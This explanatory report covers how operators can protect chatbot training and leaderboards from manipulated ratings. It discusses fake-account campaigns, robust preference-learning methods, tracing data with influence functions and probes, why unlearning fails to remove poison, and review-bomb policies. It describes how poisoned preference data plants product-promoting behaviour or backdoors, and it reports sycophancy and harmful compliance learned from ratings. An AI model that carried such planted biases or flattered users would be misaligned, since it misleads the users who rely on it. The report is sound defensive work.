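The simplest defence is to cap the number of ratings from one account that enter training. Users can still rate as often as they like. The developer picks only a few ratings from each account at random, and attackers can't see which of theirs were used.

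Capping each account's ratings per topic works better than capping its total ratings. Suppose 100 honest users each give one rating to answers about a sleep supplement, while a seller's 200 accounts give 50 ratings each. A total cap of 50 per account would let in all 10,000 false ratings, 99% of the total. A cap of one rating per account on each topic would let in 200, which is still 67%. To bring the false ratings below half, the developer could also limit the combined share from new accounts. If accounts less than six months old could supply at most 20% of a topic's ratings, they could add only 25 to the 100 from established users. An attacker with a stock of old accounts could avoid this limit.

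The next step is to remove near-duplicate prompts. Software turns each prompt into a list of numbers that represents its meaning, groups prompts whose lists are close together, and keeps a few from each group. The developer should compare answers in the same way, because an attacker can vary the prompts while rewarding the same claim. Honest people also repeat each other's questions, so this step discards some of their ratings too.

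### Correcting for flipped labels

If the developer knows roughly how many labels are wrong, it can adjust the training formula to compensate. Ray Chowdhury, Kini and Natarajan (2024), in *Provably Robust DPO*, assume that every preference label has the same chance, ε, of being the wrong way round. They replace the usual loss with this one:

corrected loss = [(1 − ε) × loss with the label as given − ε × loss with the label reversed] / (1 − 2ε)

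In the earlier example, where the better response led by 1 point, the ordinary loss was 0.31 for a correct label and 1.31 for a reversed one. If 10% of labels are reversed, the average loss rises to 0.41, and training wrongly pulls the two scores together. The corrected loss is 0.19 for a correct label and 1.44 for a reversed one, which averages 0.31, the same as with clean data.

The correction has a simple effect on percentages. If people prefer one kind of answer 80% of the time and 10% of labels are then reversed at random, the data will show 74%. The corrected loss leads the model back to the true figure:

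true share = (observed share − ε) / (1 − 2ε) = (0.74 − 0.1) / 0.8 = 80%

Ray Chowdhury and colleagues tested this by training GPT-2 to write positive film reviews from 10,000 preference pairs, 40% of them reversed. On a scale of 0 to 1, reviews from ordinary DPO scored 0.88, while those from the corrected version scored 0.99, as high as with clean labels. An older method, which treats every label as slightly uncertain, scored 0.83. Applying the same correction to a reward model raised the score after PPO from 0.78 to 0.94. In theory, the corrected method needs 1/(1 − 2ε)² times as much data as training on clean labels, where ε is the share of labels flipped. That is 1.6 times as much at a 10% flip rate and 25 times at 40%.

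Campaigns, however, push ratings in one direction rather than reversing them at random. Suppose honest users are evenly split on answers that recommend the supplement, 50 for and 50 against, and the seller adds 200 false ratings in favour. The data would then show 83% support. A developer who assumes that 10% of labels were flipped at random would correct this to 92%, further from the true 50%. In the simple reward model described earlier, the bonus for mentioning the product would rise from 1.6 points to 2.4.

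Random errors pull every result towards 50%, so the correction pushes results away from 50%, even when an attacker has manufactured the majority. Ray Chowdhury and colleagues point out that a reversed label pushes their model harder in the wrong direction than it would under ordinary DPO. Their method relies on correct labels being more common than reversed ones, which may be true of the whole dataset but false on the topic the attacker targets.

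Later methods handle noise differently. *Towards Robust Alignment of Language Models* (2024) adds a setting that adjusts the weight of each preference pair, though developers may have to tune it for each task. *Lightweight Robust Direct Preference Optimization* (2025) models uncertainty about the preferences themselves. Neither method can identify which side of a disputed topic is honest.

### Guarantees against a limited share of bad data

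Mandal, Kamalaruban and colleagues (2024), in *Corruption Robust Offline Reinforcement Learning with Human Feedback*, drop the assumption of random errors. Their attacker can inspect the whole dataset and then change up to a share ε of it in any way, including the responses as well as the labels. After filtering out responses with unusual features, their method starts from a neutral reward model and repeats two steps:

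1. Keep the 1 − ε of the ratings that the current reward model considers most probable.
2. Fit the reward model again to those ratings alone.

It stops when the fit hardly improves. The developer then trains the chatbot cautiously, allowing for the remaining uncertainty in the reward model.

Mandal and colleagues prove upper limits on how much the attacker can reduce quality. If the data cover the possible responses evenly, the limit is nearly proportional to ε. With patchier data, the limit scales with the square root or fourth root of ε, so cutting corruption a hundredfold would lower it only about tenfold or threefold. The proofs assume that rewards are a weighted sum of known features, which is much simpler than a real chatbot's reward model.

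These limits apply to average quality, so they offer little protection to a single topic. The seller's 200 false ratings would make up 0.02% of a million. With ε set at 1%, the method would discard the 10,000 ratings that fit worst. That is more than enough to include all 200, but most of the supplement's ratings are false, so among them the method would discard the honest negative ones first.

### Raters who exaggerate

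Some people distort feedback by exaggerating a sincere preference, as the subscribers do when they downvote every short answer. A training method is strategyproof if no rater can gain by misreporting a preference. *Strategyproof Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Kleine Buening, Gan and colleagues, 2025) shows that existing methods for combining conflicting preferences aren't strategyproof.

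One of their examples, adapted here to chatbot answers, has one rater who cares only about detail and another who cares only about plain wording. The method picks the answer with the higher combined value to the two raters.

| Answer | Detail | Plain wording | Total if both are honest | Total if the first rater exaggerates |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.5 | 0.5 | 1.0 | 0.5 |
| B | 0.75 | 0 | 0.75 | 0.75 |

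If both raters are honest, A wins and the first rater gets a value of 0.5. If the first rater pretends to dislike plain wording as much as they like detail, B wins, and the first rater gets 0.75 while the second gets nothing. In the worst case, one exaggerating rater among many can make the result almost arbitrarily bad.

As a remedy, the researchers estimate how much each rater values each feature, then use the median of those weights instead of the average. If five people's weights on detail are 0.1, 0.2, 0.3, 0.4 and 0.5, the average and the median are both 0.3. If the last person acts as if their weight were 10, the average jumps to 2.2 but the median stays at 0.3. That person could move the median only by acting as if their weight were below 0.3, which would lower the median when they want it higher.

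In practice the method is only approximately strategyproof, because it estimates people's weights from a limited number of ratings. The most someone could gain by lying halves when each person gives four times as many ratings.

Kleine Buening and colleagues prove that without extra assumptions, any fully strategyproof method, meaning one that gives raters no reason to misreport their preferences, can in the worst case deliver only 1/k of the possible benefit with k raters. The proof uses a classic theorem that when there are at least three possible outcomes, the only voting rules nobody can manipulate are those that let one voter decide. With 100 raters, the one who decides might choose an answer worth 1 to them and nothing to anyone else, when another answer would have been worth nearly 1 to all 100.

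The median rule avoids this by assuming that training can turn each feature of the answers up or down independently. That is doubtful for a chatbot, since more detail usually means a longer answer. The rule also needs many ratings per person. If the number of raters doubles, each must give four times as many ratings to keep one part of the error limit from growing. Paid annotators could give that many, but most members of the public rate too rarely.

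A median also doesn't reflect how strongly people feel. If 60 users slightly dislike a feature and 40 depend on it, the median rating is negative. A majority can still control the median, as the seller's 200 accounts would among 300 raters.

### Checking a batch before release

Because all these methods can fail on a single topic, the developer should compare models trained with and without each new batch of ratings. It can start by training a small reward model both ways, which takes little compute, and look for topics where the two versions' scores differ most.

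One pair of training runs isn't enough to show whether a batch of ratings changed a model's behavior, because results vary by chance. In *Which Rollout Taught It That?*, Nautiyal (2026) used reinforcement learning to train a small language model to answer one nonsense word with another. In three runs with the same settings but different random choices, the model did this on 100%, 40% and 70% of test prompts. A developer who saw a difference that large between two runs could easily blame a batch that had no effect.

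Retraining a model without some of its data is still the most direct test of whether that data caused a behaviour. In a closely matched earlier experiment, Nautiyal retrained the model without the examples that had earned a planted bonus. The behaviour fell by 35, 15 and 30 percentage points in the three runs, while removing the same number of other examples had no effect.

Topics with a sudden rise in ratings deserve separate tests. The developer can ask the old and new models several hundred open questions on the topic and count how often a claim or brand appears. If a supplement appears in 2% of 500 answers from the old model and 6% of 500 from the new one, the difference is about three times its standard error. Open questions matter because Hilel and colleagues' attack looked much stronger in multiple-choice tests than in ordinary answers. This check won't find a backdoor unless one of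 the questions happens to contain the trigger.

Developers may be able to catch some problems before training. *Predictive Data Debugging*, from Goodfire, a company that studies the inner workings of AI models, describes a way to predict which behaviours a preference dataset will strengthen or weaken under DPO. The predictions accounted for about 90% of the variation in what the model learned, and the company could trace them to the data responsible.

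### Tracing a behaviour to its ratings

Suppose the new model does recommend the supplement too often. To find out which ratings caused this, the developer can use influence functions, which estimate how the model's error on a set of trusted examples would change if one training rating counted slightly more. Ratings that would increase the error are suspect. Calculating this for each rating takes much less computation than retraining the model without that rating.

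Min, Lee and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding Impact of Human Feedback via Influence Functions*, tested the method on reward models using 15,000 preference pairs from HH-RLHF. In one test they reversed 6.6% of the labels to favour long answers, and in another they reversed 4.2% to favour flattering ones. Given one reversed label and one untouched label, the method ranked the reversed one as more harmful about 80% of the time for length and 71% for flattery. Other ways of ranking the labels reached about 60%, and guessing would give 50%.

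The method also found mistakes that were already in the data. Human reviewers judged 47 of the 100 most suspicious labels to be wrong, compared with 13 of 100 picked at random. But 38 of the suspicious labels were correct and the other 15 were ties, so a developer should review the labels on such a list rather than delete them automatically.

As few as 50 trusted examples were enough, but they have to suit the problem. When Min and colleagues took them from a different dataset, the 80% fell to 62%. For the supplement, the developer would need expert judgments of answers about sleep. Analysing 100,000 pairs took about 11 hours, most of it spent preparing the data.

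The experiment traced individual ratings rather than the accounts that gave them. An operator could add up the scores for each account, or for accounts that signed up together, because many slightly harmful ratings from one group are more suspicious than one very harmful rating.

A faster approach uses probes, which are simple detectors of patterns in a model's internal activity. According to *Concept Influence* (2026), probes do about as well as influence functions and are more than ten times faster. Goodfire's *Probe-Based Data Attribution* describes a test on OLMo 2 7B, an open model. During DPO, the model had learned to comply with certain harmful requests it used to refuse, if they came with harmless formatting instructions. Xiao and Aranguri (2026) reduced this behaviour by 63% by removing the pairs their probe ranked highest and retraining, and by 78% by switching the labels on those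 pairs instead. The test was more realistic than most because nobody had planted the bad data.

*Data filtering works a lot worse than you would expect* reports tests of probes, influence methods and AI judges on a range of behaviours, and none beat random filtering on most of them. One model kept telling users that their feelings were valid even after the researchers removed 10% of the training documents, though fewer than 0.2% of the documents contained the relevant words. The methods worked better when the researchers had mixed a distinct set of harmful examples into the data.

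This suggests that tracing is more useful against a concentrated campaign than against a habit that many honest raters each reward a little. Nautiyal cites research by Blank and colleagues in which sycophancy was spread so widely through preference data that filtering it out with a probe would have removed much of the dataset.

Tracing a planted behaviour to the training examples responsible is even harder with reinforcement learning. In Nautiyal's tests, methods that looked for the behaviour picked out those examples about four times better than chance. But a method that used only the size of each training update did nearly as well, and sometimes better, because the other methods were mostly detecting when the model was learning rather than which examples had taught it the behaviour.

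### Quarantining a period: Steam and Yelp

Once an operator suspects a campaign, it should stop using the ratings involved but keep them, along with the account, time and model version for each. It may need them as evidence, or want to restore them if they turn out to be honest.

Steam, Valve's online games shop, has done something similar since 2019. Players sometimes "review bomb" a game by posting many negative reviews in a short time to lower its score. Software looks for unusual activity and staff investigate, according to the policy reproduced in Shacknews' *Valve to remove off-topic review bombs from Steam scores*. If staff decide the reviews are off-topic, they mark the period, tell the game's developer and leave reviews from that period out of the score, as PC Gamer's *Valve takes steps against Steam review bombs* explains. The reviews stay visible, and users can choose to include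 them in the score they see, according to GamesIndustry.biz's *Steam removes "off-topic review bombs" from overall game review scores*.

Excluding a whole period is quick because staff don't have to judge every reviewer, but it also excludes honest reviews from the same days, as Rock Paper Shotgun's *Valve to remove "off topic" review bombs from Steam user scores* pointed out. Suppose 90% of a game's 10,000 reviews are positive, and then 2,000 negative reviews from a review bomb arrive in the same fortnight as 150 honest ones. The score falls to 75%. Excluding the fortnight restores it to 90% but also leaves out the 150 honest reviews.

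Human review is still necessary. Ribeiro (2026), in *Defusing the Bomb*, trained a program to detect review bombs on Steam from changes in the content and timing of reviews and in how many were negative. It scored 0.67 on a measure that combines the share of bombs caught with the share of alarms that are correct. If those two shares were equal, the program would miss about a third of the bombs, and about a third of its alarms would be false.

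Valve counts complaints about copy protection and licence terms as off-topic, reasoning that most buyers don't care about them. By that standard, it might have excluded complaints like those about *Spore*. A chatbot company would face a greater conflict of interest, because it would be deciding which complaints about its own product to ignore. It could reasonably exclude downvotes that protest against a price rise, since they have nothing to do with the answers. Downvotes from subscribers who dislike short answers are at least partly about quality, so capping them would be fairer than excluding them.

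The review site Yelp puts an alert on a business's page when it finds evidence that someone has tried to buy or fake reviews. It also pauses new reviews when news coverage draws many comments from people who may never have been customers. A leaderboard could likewise freeze a model's score and mark it as under investigation, which would at least warn anyone about to rely on it.

### Why a ranking is easier to repair than a model

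A Steam score is an aggregate of positive and negative reviews, as Valve's *User Reviews* explains, so the company can exclude some reviews and recalculate the score. A Bradley–Terry ranking takes more arithmetic, but the operator still has every vote and can recalculate the ranking without the suspect ones, much as Arena recalculated Claude Fable 5's scores using only newer votes.

A trained model doesn't store ratings separately. Every rating in a batch slightly changes parameters that the model uses for everything, and later updates build on those changes. Subtracting a rating's original update wouldn't work, because later updates would have been different without it. The damage can also spread to new data, because once a chatbot recommends the supplement, users rate those recommendations and the company may train on some of the answers.

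The cleanest repair is to go back to a copy of the model saved before the campaign and repeat the later training without the suspect ratings. If the ratings entered training in March and the company has updated the model every month since, it has to redo every update from March onwards. It should also leave out answers the affected model wrote on the topic the campaign targeted, and users' ratings of those answers. The company can do this only if it has kept the old copy and a record of which ratings went into each version.

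### What research shows about removing learned poison

Machine unlearning tries to avoid full retraining by editing the finished model so that it behaves as if it had never seen certain data. In *Machine Unlearning Fails to Remove Data Poisoning Attacks*, Pawelczyk, Di and colleagues (2024) tested eight methods on an image classifier and a GPT-2 model that judged film reviews. The conditions were generous, since each method received the exact list of poisoned examples and could use up to 10% of the computing used in the original training.

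No method consistently matched retraining, and two reduced the image classifier's accuracy to the level of guessing. The best results were against poison meant to make the classifier worse in general. With 1.5% of the data poisoned, further training on clean data raised accuracy from 81.7% to 87.7%, close to the 89.2% from retraining. But the same approach usually failed against attacks on particular images or phrases, even when overall accuracy looked normal.

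Pawelczyk and colleagues suggest two reasons, with support from tests on simpler models: poisoned examples move a model further than the same number of clean ones, and in a direction that ordinary clean data doesn't reverse. This fits Souly and colleagues' finding that opposing examples weaken a backdoor far faster than unrelated ones.

*MUBox* (2025) found that success at removing poison also varied widely with the poison's type and amount. One method worked when an image dataset had 2,500 reversed labels but lost accuracy when it had 5,000.

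An operator would rarely identify every false rating, and even retraining can fail if some remain. In *Corrective Machine Unlearning*, researchers manipulated 1% of a training set, then retrained without 80% of the manipulated examples. The remaining 20% preserved the damage. Schoepf and Foster (2024) likewise warn in *Potion* that retraining on data that still contains poison brings a backdoor back. Some unlearning methods may do better. One method weakens the parameters most closely tied to the known poison, and it removed a backdoor when researchers had identified only 10% of the manipulated data. Schoepf and Foster's version of that method cut the average loss of accuracy from 5.7% to 1.4%.

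Most of these experiments used image classifiers, so they are only a rough guide to chatbots. But they support quarantining all ratings on the affected topic, not just those from provably fake accounts. The developer can then replace the quarantined ratings with judgments from paid annotators.

### Confirming the repair and telling people

The developer should test the repaired model with new questions, including reworded ones and ones in other languages, and compare its answers with those of a version not trained on the batch. If none of 300 answers shows the behaviour, its true rate on such questions is probably below 1%.

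Passing the tests once isn't enough if the developer used unlearning instead of retraining. In *Erase or Hide?* (2025), researchers made Llama 3.2 3B forget a set of facts, so that it got none of them right. When they trained it again on 10% of those facts, its accuracy on the others rose above 60% in the worst case. Even harmless further training brought back the forgotten knowledge in most of the models they tested. A developer that updates its chatbot every month should therefore repeat the tests each time.

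The people affected also need to know about the campaign. For a leaderboard, they include the developers whose scores changed and anyone who used the ranking to choose a model or settle a bet. For a chatbot, they include users who got the false answers, since repairing the model doesn't help someone who has already followed its advice. A useful notice would give the topic, the dates, the number of ratings removed and how much the model's answers changed. It would also include what the company still doesn't know, such as whether it found every account involved.

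## How open a feedback channel should be

An operator could avoid most of these repairs by closing its feedback channel to the public, but it would then lose reports of mistakes that its staff never see, such as poor answers in a language none of them speak. Four settings let an operator choose how far to open the channel.

| Setting | Stricter choice | Gain | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who may rate | Subscribers, verified people or an invited sample | Attackers need more accounts or more expensive ones | Coverage of free users, newcomers and people without a phone |
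| What a rating may change | Ratings alert staff but don't train the model | A false rating wastes a few minutes of staff time | Speed, because staff have to act on each problem |
| How much one rater counts | Caps, and weights based on past ratings | One account can do little damage | Information from active raters, and privacy, because the operator has to keep rating histories |
| What the operator publishes | Summaries instead of votes and code | Attackers can't rehearse as accurately | Trust, because outsiders can't check the results |

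Selvam and colleagues encountered these losses when they looked for ways to make Community Notes harder to attack. Stricter identity checks would exclude legitimate contributors. CAPTCHAs or a higher threshold for showing a note would delay corrections to posts that are already spreading. They preferred to sample raters at random, which makes an attack harder without excluding anyone.

The settings also affect one another. An operator that uses ratings only to alert staff can accept them from anyone, even anonymously, but one that uses them to train the model needs to know much more about who gave them.

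### Sincere protests that look like brigades

In August 2025 OpenAI made GPT-5 the default model in ChatGPT and removed GPT-4o for most users. People who preferred the older model protested on X under the hashtag #keep4o. *Please, don't kill the only model that still feels human* (Lai, 2026) analysed 1,482 English-language posts from nine days of the protest. Only 381 accounts wrote them, an average of about four posts each. Software that looks for bursts of similar activity could easily misclassify these posts as brigading. But about 13% of them described relying on GPT-4o for work and similar tasks, and 27% described an emotional attachment to it. OpenAI restored the model within days.

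The protest continued for months. *The User Side of AI Model Lifecycles* (Wu, 2026) collected 61,846 posts up to March 2026 and found that users were also unhappy about changes to GPT-4o while it was still available. In September 2025, for example, OpenAI confirmed that ChatGPT could switch models in the middle of a sensitive conversation, regardless of which model the user had picked. An operator that dismissed the whole movement as a brigade would have missed specific complaints about its product.

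These were posts rather than ratings, but they influenced later models. OpenAI (2026) credited feedback from a subset of paying users with shaping the personality of GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.2. It also announced that it was retiring GPT-4o, which only 0.1% of users still chose each day. A small group had therefore influenced models that everyone used. Most users may have wanted the same changes, since someone who never chose GPT-4o could still like a warmer chatbot. Neither the protest nor the usage figure shows whether they did, but a survey of randomly chosen users could.

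Even if the protesters were sincere, OpenAI had a reason not to train on everything they liked. Wu notes that the company had presented GPT-5 as an improvement over GPT-4o partly because it reduced unhealthy emotional reliance.

An operator can try to distinguish protests from attacks by checking whether users coordinated, misrepresented who they were, or gave feedback unrelated to the quality of the answers. The table shows the probable result of each test in five cases.

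| Case | Coordination | Identity | Content |
|---|---|---|---|
| Subscribers agree to downvote every short answer | Flags them | Passes them | Passes most of them |
| A seller praises its supplement from 200 fake accounts | Flags them if they act alike | Flags them | Passes them |
| A seller pays 200 real people to praise it | Flags them if they act alike | Passes them | Passes them |
| Users downvote answers to protest against a company contract | Flags them | Passes them | Flags them |
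| One user rewards a false claim | Passes the user | Passes the user | Flags the user only if a reviewer spots the falsehood |

Apparent coordination is weak evidence of dishonesty, because people who react separately to the same news can look organised. *ChatGPT Uninstalls Surge Amidst Deal With US Department of War* (Lee, 2026) reports that one-star reviews of ChatGPT in Apple's App Store rose 775% in one day after OpenAI announced the deal. Uninstalls in the United States rose 295% the same day. This suggests many critics were sincere enough to give up the app, though the figures don't show whether the people who uninstalled it also wrote the reviews.

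An identity test is fairer because it doesn't penalise anyone's opinion. It would still make mistakes about families who share a computer or people with separate work and personal accounts. It also can't catch real people who lie.

A content test depends on what the operator considers relevant. Valve calls Steam reviews off-topic if their subject has no bearing on whether future buyers will be happy with the game, according to the policy quoted by Shacknews. PC Gamer reported that Valve's examples include exclusive publishing deals. Stevivor's *Steam review bombs addressed by new Valve tool* quotes Valve admitting to "long debates" about copy protection and licence terms, which it knew mattered to some players. A content test is harder to apply to chatbot ratings because a thumbs-down comes with no explanation, so a reviewer would have to guess the motive from the conversation.

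The tests measure different things, so the operator should respond differently to each. It can exclude ratings from fake accounts, limit the combined weight of a coordinated group, and send complaints about company policy to the responsible staff. In the case of the annoyed subscribers, it could also ask a random sample of users whether short answers serve them well.

### Minority raters who look anomalous

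Suppose a chatbot is poor at a language that 1% of its raters speak. They give a thumbs-down to 60% of its answers, while other users do so 20% of the time. The operator checks accounts with 20 ratings each and flags any with nine or more thumbs-down, a threshold that only 1% of other users would reach. This test would flag 94% of the people who speak that language. The remaining 6% would be those who gave the fewest thumbs-down, so their ratings would make the chatbot seem better at the language than it is.

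In *Balancing Quality and Variation*, Fleisig, Orlikowski and colleagues (2025) found a similar problem in real data. They tested three common spam filters on two datasets, ratings of harmful language and a survey of crowdworkers, in which earlier researchers had identified the spammers. The filters often removed people who merely disagreed with the majority. Most spammers' answers looked much like everyone else's, and those who stood out tended to repeat one answer rather than click at random. A filter based on agreement can give a high score to a spammer who always picks the most common answer.

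Removing fewer than 5% of raters did the least harm but left most of the spam. In the harmful-language dataset, 19 of 123 raters were spammers, so removing the lowest-scoring 4%, about five people, would leave at least 14 spammers. The researchers recommend using additional evidence, such as the time a rater spends on each task and their answers to questions with known answers. The spammers in these datasets were not known to be trying to change a model, so the results are better evidence of the risk to honest dissenters than of how to catch an attacker.

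Raters who dissent sometimes notice a problem that others miss. *Are we chasing ghosts? (2026)* explains that most annotators may overlook coded language that members of the targeted group recognise. If 3% of raters object to an answer for that reason, a majority vote will approve it.

Leaving spam in the data can also hurt minorities. *NUTMEG* (2025) describes a method for separating spam from systematic disagreement between groups. The method's accuracy for the minority fell by about 4% on average as the share of spam rose from zero to 25%. Some items had too few minority raters to distinguish spam from disagreement.

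Comparing people with others who use the same language would reduce false alarms. Steam has calculated separate scores by language for some games since August 2025, because experiences can differ between regions, according to PC Gamer's *Steam launches 'language-specific' review scores*. A game needs at least 2,000 reviews overall and 200 in a language (WN Hub, *The rating of games on Steam is now calculated*), so speakers of smaller languages may get no separate score. Lowering the minimum would include more of them but make each score easier to manipulate. Even in a group with 200 honest reviewers, 200 fake accounts would supply half the reviews. For the smallest groups, a chatbot operator would do better to pay trusted speakers to judge the answers.

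### Whether to publish votes and code

X publishes the code and ratings behind Community Notes, so Selvam and colleagues could test their attack without touching the live system. X introduced the sampling defence before the researchers published the attack, and released that code too. Truong and colleagues had used the same open code to study how hostile raters could block notes.

Attackers can also use this material. Preparing the published notes for a model that predicts their scores costs at most $20, and Selvam and colleagues conclude that X can't raise this cost much without giving up some transparency. The case for openness is also weaker because four of the paper's seven authors worked on Community Notes at xAI and might have found the flaw even if the data had been private. Truong and colleagues' work is better evidence that publication brings in outside scrutiny.

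X's 48-hour delay hides the latest ratings but doesn't stop attackers from learning from older ones. A delay would help more when an attacker has a deadline. If a leaderboard published its voting records a month late, gamblers couldn't use them to check before a bet settled whether the site had counted their false votes. But outsiders couldn't use them to expose the campaign in time either.

A partial release, such as Arena's, gives researchers data for testing new methods without giving attackers every vote. But researchers can't use it to recalculate the official ranking or find a campaign in the votes that Arena withheld. A chatbot company has another reason to withhold data, because its ratings belong to private conversations that could identify people even with their names removed. It could instead publish how many ratings it received and discarded in each language and on each broad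 topic. Outsiders could then see whether it was discarding an unusual share of complaints.

Full secrecy makes it harder for attackers to learn which of their ratings counted. But attackers can experiment, and a former employee can tell them how the filters work. Secrecy also makes it easy for a company to ignore criticism by calling it manipulation.

Kerckhoffs's principle in cryptography holds that a system should remain secure even if attackers know everything about it except a secret key. Random sampling comes close to meeting this standard, because everyone can know that X picks raters at random as long as nobody can predict or influence whom it picks. A detection threshold does not meet it, because someone who knows that nine thumbs-down will trigger a check can stop at eight. An operator should therefore publish its rules on eligibility, caps and sampling, and keep detection thresholds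 private. Independent auditors could inspect the thresholds under a confidentiality agreement.

### Open feedback and vetted panels

Don-Yehiya and colleagues argue in *The Future of Open Human Feedback* (2024) for sharing feedback beyond the large AI companies, which collect most of it and keep it private. They propose a shared pool of feedback, drawing on open-source software and citizen science. Communities would help improve specialised models that they use themselves, and their feedback would also add to the shared pool.

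Such a pool could give smaller developers data they couldn't afford to collect, and people who use a model would have a reason to keep its data accurate. But an attacker who poisoned the pool could affect every model trained on it. Wu argues more generally that companies should consider users' experience when they decide whether to replace or retire a model, because that experience can reveal the effects of a model change after release.

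A vetted panel lets the operator choose people with the right expertise, include enough speakers of small languages and pay everyone for careful work. But panel members may not judge answers as ordinary users would. *Exploring and Mitigating Adversarial Manipulation of Voting-Based Leaderboards* cites research in which workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk, a site for small paid tasks, rated generated text very differently from how school teachers did. Panel members also don't use the answers they rate, so someone paid to compare two travel plans never finds out whether the train connection works.

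Panels can be attacked too. If 200 annotators supply equal shares of the labels, one dishonest annotator supplies 0.5%, the same share that spoiled Rando and Tramèr's reward model. The operator should have several people judge the same answers and occasionally include questions with known answers. It can also use public feedback to find problems the panel would miss.

### Three designs for one chatbot

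A hypothetical chatbot has a million accounts, and its honest users volunteer 10,000 ratings a month, ten of them about sleep supplements. A supplement company controls another 200 accounts and submits ten favourable ratings of its product from each. The table compares three ways to use the feedback. In the second design, the operator invites 100,000 randomly chosen accounts a month to rate answers it selects. As in the earlier example of random invitations, 5% of the invited honest users reply, and all of the invited fake accounts do.

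| | Ratings only find problems | Invited sample trains the model | All ratings train the model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Public ratings used in training | None | About 5,000 | 12,000 |
| Attacker's share of them | None | 0.4% | 17% |
| Attacker's share on sleep supplements | None | 0.4% on average | 99.5% |
| Main weakness | Depends on staff time | Misses rare problems | Easy to manipulate |
| Best suited to | Medicine, law, elections and safety | General helpfulness and tone | Minor preferences that are easy to reverse |

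In the first design, staff investigate complaints and paid experts write or judge the training examples. The supplement company can't train the model directly, and its sudden burst of positive ratings may lead staff to examine the answers about sleep. But reading all 12,000 ratings at four minutes each would take 800 hours a month, so staff would have to read a sample. An attacker could submit thousands of false complaints to make genuine ones harder to find. Honest users may also lose patience if nothing seems to change. When OpenAI invited questions about GPT-5.1 on Reddit, the post drew more than 1,200 comments and 1,300 downvotes within hours, The Decoder reported. Most replies were sharply critical, and staff answered only a few.

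The invited sample is a better source of training data for everyday preferences but less useful for rare mistakes. An error that affects one answer in 10,000 has only a 39% chance of appearing among 5,000 randomly chosen answers. A language used by 1% of raters would get about 50 ratings, so the operator should invite more of its speakers and give each of their ratings less weight to keep the overall results representative. The operator should also check whether people who ignore the invitations differ from those who reply.

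Training on every rating lets the model learn quickly from the widest range of users, but it can go wrong even without an attacker. According to OpenAI, the flattering GPT-4o update of April 2025, which was trained partly on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, also fuelled users' anger and encouraged impulsive actions. Training on every rating is therefore suitable only where a bad result would do little harm and be easy to notice and reverse, such as when the model chooses between lists and paragraphs.

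The designs would also handle the subscribers' protest differently. In the first, staff would see a surge of complaints and decide what to do. In the second, the operator would learn roughly how many users shared the complaint before changing the model. In the third, the protesters could make the answers longer for everyone without any decision by the operator.

Most general-purpose chatbots would do best with the second design for everyday preferences and the first for high-stakes subjects. They can still have a thumbs-down button under every answer, as long as those volunteered ratings go to staff and not straight into training.
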